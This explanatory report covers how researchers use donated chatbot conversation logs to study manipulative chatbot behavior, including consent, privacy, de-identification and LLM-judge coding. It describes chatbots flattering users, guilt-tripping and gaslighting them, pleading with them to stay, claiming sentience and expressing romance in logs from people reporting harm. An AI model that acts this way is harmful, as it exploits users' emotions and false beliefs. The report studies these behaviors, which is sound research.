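# Donated conversation logs as evidence of manipulative chatbot behavior

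## What a donated conversation log is and how researchers obtain one

A donated conversation log, or donated log, is a record of a person's own chatbot conversations that the person knowingly gives to researchers. Researchers ask users for these logs because the companies that run chatbots keep records of the conversations, but outside researchers normally can't see them. This is a form of data donation, in which people obtain their own data from a company and give it to a study under informed consent. Researchers used data donation to study TikTok and other social media before they turned to chatbots. With chatbots, they have used it to learn what people ask about and, more recently, whether chatbots flatter, mislead or emotionally pressure users.

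Researchers depend on logs donated by users because companies publish little that outsiders can check. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described how Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, uses AI models to sort and summarize conversations so that no employee has to read them. They reported that coding, writing and research were the most common uses in one million Claude conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, object that company reports of this kind contain only summary statistics, which outsiders cannot re-analyze. This is a serious problem for the study of manipulation, because if a company never counted how often its chatbot makes a departing user feel guilty, an outsider cannot go back to the conversations and count. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), who studied the logs of 19 people reporting psychological harm in *Characterizing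 Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, ask companies to share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

### Where conversations for study come from

Tamkin and colleagues analyzed a million conversations from platform-held logs, the complete records kept by the company that runs the chatbot. These logs are the best basis for counting how often something occurs because they don't depend on users volunteering their conversations.

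A donated log is a copy of one user's part of that record. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected donated logs from 300 people, with conversations dating back to December 2022.

A public transcript is all or part of a conversation that its user, a journalist or a court has made public and that nobody gave to a particular study. Examples include an odd ChatGPT exchange that someone posts a link to and chats that a court releases with a complaint. ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share through a browser extension, consists of such transcripts. WildChat is harder to classify because it comes from an independent chatbot service that runs on OpenAI's models and whose users know in advance that their conversations will be shared. Karnam and colleagues worry that people behave differently when they know they are being recorded.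 They also found that nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users left only one conversation, so researchers can rarely follow a user over time. The same text can also belong to more than one category. For example, some of the people who gave their logs to Moore and colleagues also showed them to reporters.

In a scripted persona test, a researcher or a program plays an invented user, such as a lonely student who has just moved to a new city, types her lines into the chatbot and records the replies. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) is even further from real life, because language models wrote both the user's and the chatbot's lines in every conversation.

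### Manipulation and its neighbors

In this report, manipulative behavior means chatbot output that influences a person by exploiting emotion, attachment or false belief instead of engaging their judgment. For example, a user might tell her companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it might reply that it gets frightened when she leaves and beg her to stay. That reply exploits her attachment and the false belief that the chatbot waits for her while she is away.

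To get her to sleep, the chatbot might have reminded her that her exam starts at eight and that she has slept badly all week. That would be ordinary persuasion, an attempt to change what she does by giving her a reason she can weigh and reject. An offer to write her a quick quiz on tomorrow's chapter before she goes would be engagement-seeking behavior, which is output that tends to prolong or renew a conversation, whether or not it is manipulative. If she had shown the chatbot a mediocre poem and it had called her the finest poet of her generation, that would be sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or elevate the user regardless of merit.

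These categories overlap. Flattery becomes manipulative when it influences people through a false belief about themselves, and the midnight plea is both engagement-seeking and manipulative. The definition also leaves out intention, because a transcript contains only the words and their order. Readers could never apply the label if they first had to establish what the model or its maker intended.

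In practice, manipulation is hardest to distinguish from persuasion. Contro and colleagues took seven tactics from a list by the philosopher Robert Noggle, including guilt-tripping, fear enhancement, emotional blackmail and gaslighting (making people doubt their own perceptions). They prompted GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write conversations in which the chatbot used one of these tactics, was merely persuasive, or was simply helpful. Paid annotators found manipulation in 84% of the conversations meant to be manipulative, 75% of those meant to be only persuasive, and 10% of those meant to be helpful. Either the models often used manipulative tactics when told only to persuade, or the annotators counted a good deal of hard selling as manipulation. We can't tell which from the percentages alone, and the models are at least two generations old.

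### What a log might prove

If a donated log contains a chatbot's midnight plea to a user, someone could cite it to argue that the chatbot behaved manipulatively, that it often does so, that it harmed the user, or that the company built it to act this way. These four claims need quite different evidence.

The easiest claim to establish is that the behavior occurred. This requires an authentic record, enough of the surrounding conversation to see what the user had asked for, and a definition that other readers can apply to the same passage. Role-play is the usual source of error. If the user asked the chatbot to play a clingy vampire, its pleading is part of a game she set up. Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision before the language model that labeled their transcripts could distinguish role-play tolerably well from what participants meant. Outside confirmation strengthens a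 case, and they had some because journalists had investigated the real-life events in several of the logs. One sound example is enough to show that the behavior occurred, no matter how many other conversations don't show it.

The measured frequency of the behavior can depend heavily on whether it is counted per conversation or per user, so giving only one rate can mislead. In a study on a different subject, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 people with the times when those people were completing paid online studies, to see who had used ChatGPT to help with the answers. About 68% of the people had done so at least once, but only 1% of their 712,930 submissions involved ChatGPT's help, and 21 people accounted for nearly two thirds of those cases.

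Studies also differ in what they count as a conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella count each ChatGPT session as one conversation, whereas Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, divide long histories by topic and count each stretch on a single topic as one. Rates "per conversation" from the two studies are therefore not comparable. A rate also describes only the people whose logs were studied. In the logs of Moore and colleagues, chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, but that figure does not apply to chatbot users in general, since the 19 participants entered the study because they reported harm.

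A transcript can rarely establish how the chatbot's behavior affected the user. That would require outside evidence, such as measurements of the person's state before and after, a comparison with similar people who did not get such replies, and ideally an experiment that assigns the replies at random. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say they can see people asking health questions but cannot see whether the answers helped. Even effects within the conversation are hard to establish. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, but it is just as possible that people who were already absorbed in the chatbot steered toward romance and would have stayed anyway. The researchers leave both explanations open.

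The hardest claim for outsiders to prove is why the product behaves this way. The midnight plea could stem from training that rewarded long sessions, hidden instructions from the company, a character description that another user wrote, or love stories in the training text. To tell which, researchers would need training records, the instructions themselves, results of the company's product experiments, or internal documents. Moore and colleagues note that companies often deny optimizing for time spent, and a log can't show whether that is true.

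Outsiders can test part of this. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied when chatbots search the web. They sent the same 1,000 user questions to several OpenAI models and swapped the models' instructions about searching. The model o4-mini searched on 634 questions with its own instructions and on 478 with those of another model, GPT-5.3-chat. With those same instructions, GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 140. The instructions affected how often a model searched, but the model itself mattered more. Manipulative replies raise the same problem, because an outsider who reads only the reply cannot tell how much of it came from the instructions and how much from the model.

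### The export file: InVivoGPT as a worked example

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives individuals the right to obtain the personal data a company processes about them. For ChatGPT users, this data includes their conversations. Users can also download their whole history with ChatGPT's built-in export function. Karnam and colleagues used the right of access to build InVivoGPT, the dataset of 300 donated histories.

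The researchers recruited on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research, and filtered for people who said they used ChatGPT. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and at least 90 days of activity. This rule suits a study of how each person's use changes over the years, but it excludes almost all casual users. Only 837 of the 2.6 million people in WildChat would have qualified.

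The team told participants about the risks of donating, which are considerable, and obtained their explicit consent. Participants then followed detailed instructions for requesting their data and uploaded the files to a donation website that the team had built itself. Afterwards they filled in a survey about their chatbot habits and their demographics. (The order varies little between studies. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), for instance, participants had to click "I Agree" on the consent form before they received any export instructions.)

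Donors earned up to $12, depending on what they gave. They had to donate their conversations, which earned them $5. They could also complete a survey for $2, donate other files such as PDFs and images for $3, and provide the list of conversations they had shared with other people and their ratings of ChatGPT's replies for $1 each. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the team gathered about 138,000 conversations containing 825,000 turns, a turn being one user prompt and the reply to it. The average donor contributed 461 conversations spread over roughly two years.

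Of the 300 donors, 149 lived in the United States, where a European privacy law is of little direct use to them. Presumably they could take part because OpenAI offers the export to everyone. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella relied on the export function instead of the legal request. They recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and asked them to export their conversations. A script on each participant's machine removed names and email addresses before the upload. The researchers collected 202,590 conversations this way. They chose ChatGPT because its export gives users a complete history with dates and times. The data therefore exclude people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp, a search engine or Google's Gemini.

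Researchers tend to use large donations like this in several papers. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses the same 1,252 histories, so adding the two studies' donors together would count the same people twice. Amani and colleagues added ten ChatGPT users to InVivoGPT and applied its procedure to Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, with about 100 donors for each.

Studies can offer participants something besides money. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), researchers built a tool that lets people upload their ChatGPT or Claude histories and gives them in return an analysis of their own use and how it has changed. The data came from 52 participants who had each had more than 50 conversations with a chatbot and regularly used one for personal or subjective questions.

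### What the file holds and what it may lack

Karnam and colleagues describe a ChatGPT archive as a set of files. They did not collect the file containing the user's profile, which includes a name, phone number and email address. The conversation file contains everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT replied, along with the time of each message, the model that produced the reply, and ID numbers for the conversation and the message. Other files list shared conversations, ratings, and uploaded or generated documents. The histories that Amani and colleagues collected also include the chatbot's web queries, the search results and the pages it cited.

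For research on manipulation, the timestamps and model names in a log are nearly as useful as the text. They let a researcher see that a chatbot pleaded with a user at midnight, that the user kept typing until two, and whether such pleas became more or less common after the company switched models. Logs obtained in other ways often lack some of this information. Moore and colleagues, for example, could not determine which model nine of their 19 participants had been talking to.

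Even a full export may lack some of what shaped a reply, such as the system prompt, the instructions that a company puts before a conversation and that the user normally does not see. Amani and colleagues took the system prompts for their experiment from reverse-engineered copies that other people had posted on the web, and nobody outside the company can be sure those copies are accurate. ChatGPT can also store notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations, but the files that Karnam and colleagues list include no separate record of these notes. If a reply plays on a grief that the user mentioned months before, the researcher may find the earlier conversation and still not know what information the model had when it wrote the reply.

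A donated log may be incomplete. Users can delete chats before they export, and researchers may have no way to count the missing ones. An export from one company also leaves out conversations on other companies' chatbots. Of the 408 donors Sehgal and colleagues studied, 312 used another chatbot more than once a month, and the team collected none of those histories. A donor whose log contains nothing troubling may therefore have had troubling conversations on a different app.

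### Routes that bypass the export

A browser extension can copy conversations from a chatbot's website without a request to the company. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, collected conversations this way from users of Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters. The research team wrote a Chrome extension that saved a participant's conversations as a structured text file. Participants could read the file and remove anything too sensitive to share. The conversations stayed on the participant's own device until the participant uploaded the file at the end of a survey. 237 people donated their conversations. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the preprint of the same study, describes the same procedure.

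Redacting logs before upload gives donors control over what they share, but it also alters the evidence. Donors may well most want to hide the passages where a companion chatbot pressured them hardest. Deleting the user's side of an exchange can also make the chatbot's reply look stranger, or more innocent, than it was.

Moore and colleagues collected part of their material in a simpler way. From September 2025 to January 2026, they ran an online survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. The survey asked for a few demographic details, a description of what had happened and an upload of the chat logs, and every question was optional. The team found volunteers through public announcements, a private social media site, word of mouth and referrals from journalists. A survey like this needs no special software and accepts whatever people have saved, but the material is uneven.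 The team had to drop some logs in formats that were hard to process, such as image files.

The researchers got the rest of their logs through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. With each person's consent, the organization had identifying details removed before the researchers read the logs. People in distress may trust a support group sooner than a university, and such a group can reach severe cases that general recruitment sites would miss. But the researchers received no demographic information with these logs and had less direct contact with the donors.

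Researchers can get large sets of conversation logs from commercial data panels. Measure Protocol, a company that supplies data on people's online behavior, pays its members to complete data-sharing tasks, and members can choose to contribute their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. Wang and colleagues at the consultancy Stripe Partners analyzed a set of these histories from 2,626 people in the United States, with more than 1.1 million user prompts from July to October 2025. They received the conversations without direct identifiers. Buying access to a panel spares researchers the recruiting, but the vendor decides what the data includes. This set included the messages from both sides and the time of each message. It covered four months, while a full export can cover years.

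### When nobody donates

Even a well-designed donation tool may attract no donors. For *Emotional Risks and Ethical Challenges in AI Companionship* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton University, a student built a browser extension to capture conversations from the ChatGPT page, and a website where participants could review them, edit or delete individual chats, and then donate the result. In principle, this gave donors more control than InVivoGPT did, but no one submitted a log. The student instead used 25,000 companionship-related conversations from WildChat, whose users had chosen to use a public research service, so the thesis did not study the private conversations that the tool was meant to collect.

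A student project can fail to attract donors for many reasons, such as a small budget or limited reach, so the zero doesn't measure how many people would refuse. Sehgal and colleagues report more informative figures from the study that first collected their ChatGPT histories. The 2,884 eligible people were adults who had completed more than ten studies on Prolific and used ChatGPT at least once a week. Of these, 767 (about 27%) finished the study and donated their history.

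## Consent and privacy when the donation is a private conversation

Donors can share their chatbot history with a click, but it is much harder for them to know what they have agreed to. Their consent is informed if they understand what they are sharing, what others could learn from it, who may use it later, and whether they can take it back. This is fairly easy with a questionnaire, because people read each question before they answer it. But a chatbot history contains things donors typed years ago for other purposes, and hardly anyone would reread it all before donating.

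### What donors need to understand

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied 1.24 million messages that ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan wrote and donated. Using a language model, they flagged 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. The flagged messages appeared throughout people's histories, so a donor who skimmed only the last few weeks would miss most of them.

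Searching the file for obvious identifiers wouldn't help much either. About a quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education and 12% concerned mood or personality, while only 1.5% gave the user's age. People reveal most of this while asking for help with something else. One student in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* asked ChatGPT to draft an email to a professor about a late assignment and to mention that mental health problems had got in the way. The student might not remember that disclosure years later.

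Readers of a donated log can also infer things the donor never typed. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of privacy leaks in AI assistants, lists examples: a person who asks for low-FODMAP meals may have irritable bowel syndrome, a traveler who needs a mini-fridge for medication may have type 1 diabetes, and one who has to be back before sundown on Friday may be an observant Jew. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites research in which language models inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from people's writing. A consent form that lists only what the file contains therefore omits some of what the donor reveals.

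*From Retrieval to Synthesis* describes its consent procedure in detail. The 36 undergraduates read an online form that explained the purpose of the study, the data requested (their full history of prompts and replies) and the main risk, that something in the conversations might identify them. The team promised not to collect names, to use email addresses only to send payments, to store them apart from the conversations, and afterwards to replace each with a one-way hash, a scrambled code that is hard to turn back into an address.

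Students could withdraw at any time, but the researchers couldn't delete a history once it was uploaded, because they had protected students from exposure by keeping no record of whose it was. To their credit, they explained this limit on the form. A team could make later deletion possible by giving each donor a random code to quote, although this wouldn't help a donor who loses the code, and nobody can withdraw a log from published results.

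It is less clear in this case whether consent covers later use. According to the form, the team might use de-identified data in future research and share it in aggregated form. The researchers now plan to publish the de-identified dataset after further checks. It contains the text of individual messages, each with a time and a user ID. A student could reasonably have taken "aggregated" to mean totals and averages.

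Donors may also want to know which companies will process their messages during the study. Moore and colleagues used a Google model to label their participants' conversations, most of which were with OpenAI's models. They removed identifying details first, but someone who has told ChatGPT about a breakdown might still object to a second company receiving the text. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* avoided this by using only a model run on the researchers' own computers.

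### Contextual integrity and what users say they accept

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why it can be wrong to pass on something that a person shared freely. In her view, information should flow by the norms of the setting in which it was shared. Patients expect their doctor to send a test result to a specialist, but not to their employer. Whether a flow fits the norms depends on the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and the transmission principle, which is Nissenbaum's term for conditions such as confidentiality or consent.

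Donating a chat log changes who receives the information and the conditions under which it is shared. The privacy norms that applied to the original conversation are hard to identify, because people use the same chatbot as a doctor, a diary, a search engine and a colleague, sometimes within an hour.

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied what matters to users when someone obtains their ChatGPT conversations. They recruited 300 adult ChatGPT users in the United States and showed each 30 short scenarios. The scenarios varied in seven ways: who received the conversations, in which country, for what purpose, which conversations they received, whether the user had been asked or told, whether the conversations were anonymized, and whether software had removed personal details. Respondents rated how appropriate each use was and how much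 it would concern them, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

The average appropriateness rating was 37.6, well below the neutral point of 50. It fell by about 4 points if nobody had told the user, by 2 if personal details stayed in, and by a little over 1 if the conversations weren't anonymized. The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference, even between university researchers and a big technology company, or between studying the risks of AI and personalizing advertisements.

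Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about safeguards such as informed consent than about who gets the data, but their numbers support a weaker claim. Respondents rated being told about the collection almost the same as being asked beforehand, with a gap of 0.4 points that could easily be chance. They seem to have minded not being told more than not being asked. Even when a hospital received anonymized conversations with prior consent and without personal details, the estimated rating was only about 41, so the safeguards made sharing less objectionable but still not acceptable to the average respondent. Respondents also had to judge 30 similar scenarios and may have stopped reading the details closely, which would hide real differences between recipients.

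General attitudes are a poor guide to what a particular person will agree to. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine language models facts about each of 1,000 people from five surveys, including the one by Tran and colleagues, and had the models predict each person's answers to questions about sharing data. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers, and people's stated attitudes to privacy were often not the best predictor. Most of these answers concern imagined situations, so they may not match what people do when they receive a real request. To know whether someone would donate a log for a certain purpose, a research team has to ask that person.

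### People in the chats who never agreed

A donated log is often about other people as well as the donor. A user who asks how to comfort her sister after a miscarriage has told the chatbot something private about her sister, and if she donates the log, she tells the researchers too. About 17,000 of the messages that Zaman and Garimella studied were mainly about family life and relationships. Work chats raise the same problem when people paste in emails from colleagues or clients.

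*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* makes this point about phones.

In that 2026 study, a language model drew conclusions from people's phone data, including some about their children or others close to them. Chat logs probably reveal more about such people, since users describe their relatives and friends in full sentences.

Removing names gives little protection to the people a donor mentions. If a log describes "my sister" and her miscarriage, anyone who recognizes the donor knows who the sister is. Researchers can't easily ask the sister for permission, because they would have to tell her that the donor had discussed her miscarriage with a chatbot. They can delete such passages or leave them out of anything they publish. A study of manipulation mainly needs the chatbot's replies, but even these often repeat what the donor said about other people.

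### Donors whose consent is in doubt

Research ethics boards generally accept paying people for their time, but they worry about undue inducement, an offer so attractive that people ignore risks they would otherwise take seriously. The students in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* received $10, plus $2 for each friend they referred, up to five friends. These sums are small, but the referral payment gave students a reason to talk their friends into donating. Zaman and Garimella set payments above the local hourly minimum wage in each country, which is fair for the time an export takes but doesn't reflect how sensitive the file is. Karnam and colleagues paid separately for each kind of data, which gives donors who are short of money a reason to add photos and documents they would rather not share.

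The survey by Tran and colleagues suggests that a financial incentive may make people slightly more willing to share the data they guard most closely. On average, respondents rated their willingness to let a chatbot read their email at 17 out of 100 in exchange for more personal answers, and at 25 in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month. Even for the subscription, they leaned heavily toward refusing. For their chat history, the two ratings were nearly equal, at 63 and 61.

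The logs of the 19 participants studied by Moore and colleagues all contained signs of delusional thinking. Every participant had treated the chatbot as a person, and 15 had expressed romantic interest in it. One told the chatbot that a true friend wouldn't abandon it after one fight, even if it had lied. A donor who feels this way might refuse because donating seems like betraying a confidant, or agree in the hope that scientists will confirm that the chatbot is alive. Either decision rests on a false belief about what the log is. Someone in an acute crisis may also agree to things they would refuse a month later.

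Researchers can wait until the crisis has passed, ask for consent a second time, or work through a support group that knows the person. They also need to decide what to do if they find a recent suicide plan in a log. If they have removed every link between logs and donors, as the team did with the students, they cannot contact the person.

Studies usually admit only adults, but this doesn't keep out messages written by minors. The histories in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* run from each user's first conversation to February 2026. Because ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a donor who had just turned 18 could have handed over messages typed at 14 or 15. Recruiting teenagers directly would normally require a parent's permission, and the parent may want to read the conversations first. Teenagers who confided in a chatbot to avoid telling their parents would then have good reason not to take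 part. Researchers therefore know least about a group at the center of public concern. Two of the widely reported suicides that Moore and colleagues mention were of boys aged 14 and 16.

Some of the logs in their study came from family members, and one participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The law offers little guidance on a dead person's log. The GDPR doesn't cover the data of the dead, and US federal rules on human-subjects research define a subject as a living individual. People who have died may have told a chatbot things they hid from the relatives who now decide what happens to the log. Those relatives may also have their own interests, such as a lawsuit against the company or a wish to understand the death. A careful team would ask whether the person ever said what should happen to the chats, and leave out passages the study doesn't need.

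### De-identification, step by step

Researchers de-identify logs by removing or replacing details that could reveal who a person is. Suppose a user has typed: "Tell Dr. Okafor I can't come in on Tuesday, Theo has another seizure appointment in Leeds." A program first finds phone numbers and email addresses by their fixed patterns, and uses a model trained on labeled text to spot the names of people, places and organizations. Here it should catch Okafor, Theo and Leeds. It then replaces each one with a label such as PERSON or with an invented name that keeps the sentence readable. Finally, people read the result and remove whatever the program missed. Even if this all works, the sentence still reveals that someone close to the writer has seizures.

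For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from the logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm, so that they could replay parts of the conversations to other models. They ran the transcripts through Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects identifiers, and Faker, a program that generates replacements. Eight members of the team then read excerpts of up to 20 messages and removed identifiers the programs had missed. Some of the invented names were full names with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat and might show a model that it is being tested.

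The team kept the excerpts short partly because it could not reliably de-identify longer ones. The excerpts contain about 12,600 of the 391,562 messages in the logs, counting some more than once, so the careful reading covered roughly 3% of the material.

De-identification fails on long logs partly because missed identifiers add up. If programs and readers together overlooked one identifier in every thousand messages, a 20-message excerpt would have about a 2% chance of containing one, while a log of 20,000 messages, close to the average in this collection, would contain about 20. Harmless details add up too. Thousands of people work nights, and thousands have a bad knee, a daughter who swims or a quarrel with their landlord, but all four may be true of only one person. No program can find a single identifying detail to delete in that case, because only the combination identifies the person.

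Some of these participants' stories had already appeared in the news, which makes the participants easier to identify. A reader who knows the article could match its events to the log even if all names were removed.

To test how much personal information can be inferred after redaction, Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which donors stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to guess the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 donors from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of actual cases the model found, where 1 is perfect.

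| What the model guessed | Always guessing the most common answer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

When the model settled on the right country or gender, it usually did so within the first 5% of a person's messages. The country result is the least surprising, since most Brazilians write in Portuguese. The model also relied heavily on stereotypes, such as the idea that technical questions come from men. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Redacted logs can therefore reveal personal details about some donors and lead to false inferences about others. An age bracket and a country don't reveal a donor's name, though, and the experiment didn't measure how often someone could track down a donor.

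### Health details in donated ChatGPT histories

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, two researchers at Rutgers University measured how much health information such histories contain. They analyzed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 donors, apparently the same people as in the guessing experiment, since the numbers from each country match. They used Llama 3.3 70B to read the users' side of each conversation, rate its privacy risk from 1 to 5 and sort health disclosures into seven categories. They counted only what users had typed about their health, not what a reader might infer, so their figures exclude clues like the mini-fridge.

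About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information. (The paper gives the number as 38,165, but its breakdown adds up to 37,828.) Most of these conversations posed a low risk, for example by mentioning an age in a question about exercise. About 3.6% of all conversations received one of the two highest risk scores. Among the conversations with health information, 16% described symptoms, 8.6% named a hospital, clinic or doctor, and 8.1% disclosed a stigmatized matter such as a mental health problem, a sexually transmitted infection or drug use. The model found a medical record number or a similar identifier in 632 conversations. The two researchers checked 200 of the model's decisions and judged 94% correct. They drew this sample from across the health categories, so it is better evidence about false alarms than about disclosures the model missed.

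The histories had already gone through automatic redaction, which was supposed to replace names and locations with labels, but the model still reported named hospitals and patient identifiers. Either the redaction missed them, which would be a privacy failure, or the model inferred from the surrounding text that something of the kind had been there, which would be a measurement failure. We can't tell from the totals alone which happened more often.

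The researchers also found 7,051 records of ChatGPT saving a note about a user to its memory. In 95% of cases, they found no phrase such as "remember this" in the user's preceding message, though some users may have asked less directly. They report health details in 41% of the notes but rate 82% as posing no privacy risk, which is hard to reconcile. One of their examples, with details disguised, records that a user is in treatment for opioid addiction. These notes matter for consent because donors may hand over a company's summary of them without ever having read it.

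### Letting others check a finding without exposing donors

If researchers report that a chatbot manipulated its users, other researchers will want to read the messages. For their study of delusional spirals, Moore and colleagues published their definitions, their labeling tool and the labels it produced, but they will not release the full logs. Outsiders can count how often a label occurs but usually can't judge whether a message was labeled correctly. Releasing full logs, however, can expose personal information. Tran and colleagues report that ShareGPT was withdrawn because it contained Social Security numbers and other personal details. Withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

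Redaction on the donor's own device protects donors earliest, but nobody can later check what is missing.

Researchers can instead keep fuller logs on a secure server. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* stored the students' histories in a cloud service that met US standards for health data and analyzed them on a university system with two-factor login. Such a server can also let approved outsiders analyze the logs but not copy the text. This allows them to check the findings, but somebody has to pay for the server and vet the visitors for years, and an approved visitor could still recognize a donor.

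A deletion date limits how long donated logs are at risk of leaking, and it suits donors who don't want an old crisis on file forever. After that date, though, nobody can use the logs to settle a dispute or relabel the messages with better methods.

Researchers who receive the logs under a data use agreement promise not to identify anyone or pass the text on. The agreement binds only those who sign it and can't undo a leak. Moore and colleagues say in the ethics statement of *DelusionEval* that they released their reviewed excerpts under such an agreement, but elsewhere in the paper they say they released the code and not the data.

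Zaman and Garimella recommend combining secure servers with agreements that forbid identification and profiling. They also want data holders to run a model over redacted logs to check what can still be inferred. For research on manipulation, it would be sensible to share short, carefully reviewed excerpts under an agreement and keep the full logs on a secure server. Outsiders could then judge the labels from the excerpts, and those who needed to check a rate could apply to use the server.

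### When companies put chats to new uses

Donors see a form and can refuse, but users have much less say when the company that holds their chats finds a new use for them. Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary of the complaint, *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, the state accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to train its model and of hiding important facts about how it collected and used children's data. These allegations concern reuse within the company, not transfer to someone else.

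If an AI company went bankrupt, its chat logs could pass to a new owner. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* cites lawyers at another firm, who point out that a company's privacy policy almost certainly never listed training a competitor's model as a use of people's data. They add that a sale approved by a bankruptcy court may not free the buyer from the GDPR or California's privacy law.

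## How a transcript is coded for manipulative behavior

Researchers first write a list of codes, which are defined labels such as "claims to be sentient". An LLM judge, a language model instructed to assign codes or scores, then labels the logs. The researchers check a small sample of its decisions, but nobody reads every message. A reported result, such as chatbots claiming to be sentient in 21.2% of their messages, depends on choices made at every step. Moore and colleagues describe their choices in enough detail for an outsider to follow them.

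### Writing the codes

Before coding a ChatGPT conversation, researchers have to choose which version of it to code. ChatGPT exports a chat as a branching tree, with a new branch wherever the user edited a message or asked for a different reply. Moore and colleagues kept one branch per conversation, normally the one marked as current in the file. If a user rejected three distant replies before getting an affectionate one, the coded version may contain only the affectionate one.

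Five members of the team then read three logs in full, along with samples from the others, and noted recurring themes. They added ideas from psychiatric questionnaires and diagnostic manuals, with guidance from a psychiatrist on the team. This gave them 53 draft codes. Over three rounds, they labeled messages by hand, had the judge label the same messages, and rewrote the definitions wherever the labels differed. They ended up with 28 codes, 18 for the chatbot's messages and 10 for the user's.

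The team chose which behaviors to code partly by their potential harm and partly by how common they were in these 19 people's logs. A chatbot behavior that rarely came up in those logs therefore had little chance of getting a code, however common it might be elsewhere.

Each code in the finished codebook has a description, a list of exclusions and up to 12 examples, some of which fit the code and some of which don't. The code for sentience covers "I love you" and "I wanted this to happen", because both attribute feelings or intentions to the chatbot. It excludes "I understand what you are saying", which is only a figure of speech.

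### From a score to a percentage

One person spending ten seconds on each message would need about 1,090 hours to read all 391,562 messages once. Moore and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to code them. For each code, they gave the model the definition, the examples, the message to be scored and the three messages before it. The model had to explain its decision briefly, quote the words that supported it, and give a score from 0 (no match) to 10 (a perfect match).

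For most codes, the team counted a score of 7 or more as a match. They raised the cutoff to 9 for the codes about suicide and violence and for four others. A higher cutoff removes false alarms but also discards real cases. The scores have no fixed meaning, so a 7 doesn't imply a 70% chance that the code applies. For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues reused 16 of the codes with a different judge and lowered the cutoff for the harm codes from 9 to 5. The two studies' rates for those codes are therefore not directly comparable.

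The last step is to calculate a rate, either by averaging across participants or by pooling all their messages. Moore and colleagues calculated a rate for each participant and averaged the 19 rates, so a person with 125 messages counts as much as one with 121,415. By this method, chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of their messages. Pooling gives a higher figure. The judge flagged 45,086 romantic messages in total, which is roughly 23% of the chatbots' messages if they wrote about half of all messages.

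### Checking the judge with Cohen's kappa

For each code, the team tested the judge on 10 messages it had flagged and 10 random ones, 560 in all. Three researchers labeled each message without seeing the judge's decision, and the team treated the majority label as correct. All the raters co-wrote the study and knew the codebook well, so outsiders would probably agree with one another less often.

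The judge matched the human majority on 77.9% of the messages. Some of those matches are luck, since two people who label messages by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this sample, the judge marked 299 of the 560 messages yes (53.4%), and the human majority marked 191 yes (34.1%). If their answers were independent, both would be yes for 18.2% of the messages and both would be no for 30.7%, so chance agreement is 48.9%. Observed agreement was 77.9%, which gives a kappa of (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or about .57. The published figure, calculated without rounding, is .566.

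The researchers' agreement with one another was .613 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed among themselves, partly because the task is hard. All three raters gave the same answer on only 74% of the messages.

*DelusionEval* shows why accuracy alone is a poor way to choose a judge. On its 16 codes, GPT-5.1 matched the human majority slightly more often than Gemini did (79.8% against 77.9%), but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower (.509 against .562). Those figures imply chance agreement of about 59% for GPT-5.1 and 50% for Gemini. GPT-5.1 probably answered "no" more often, which produces many matches by chance when most of the correct answers are "no".

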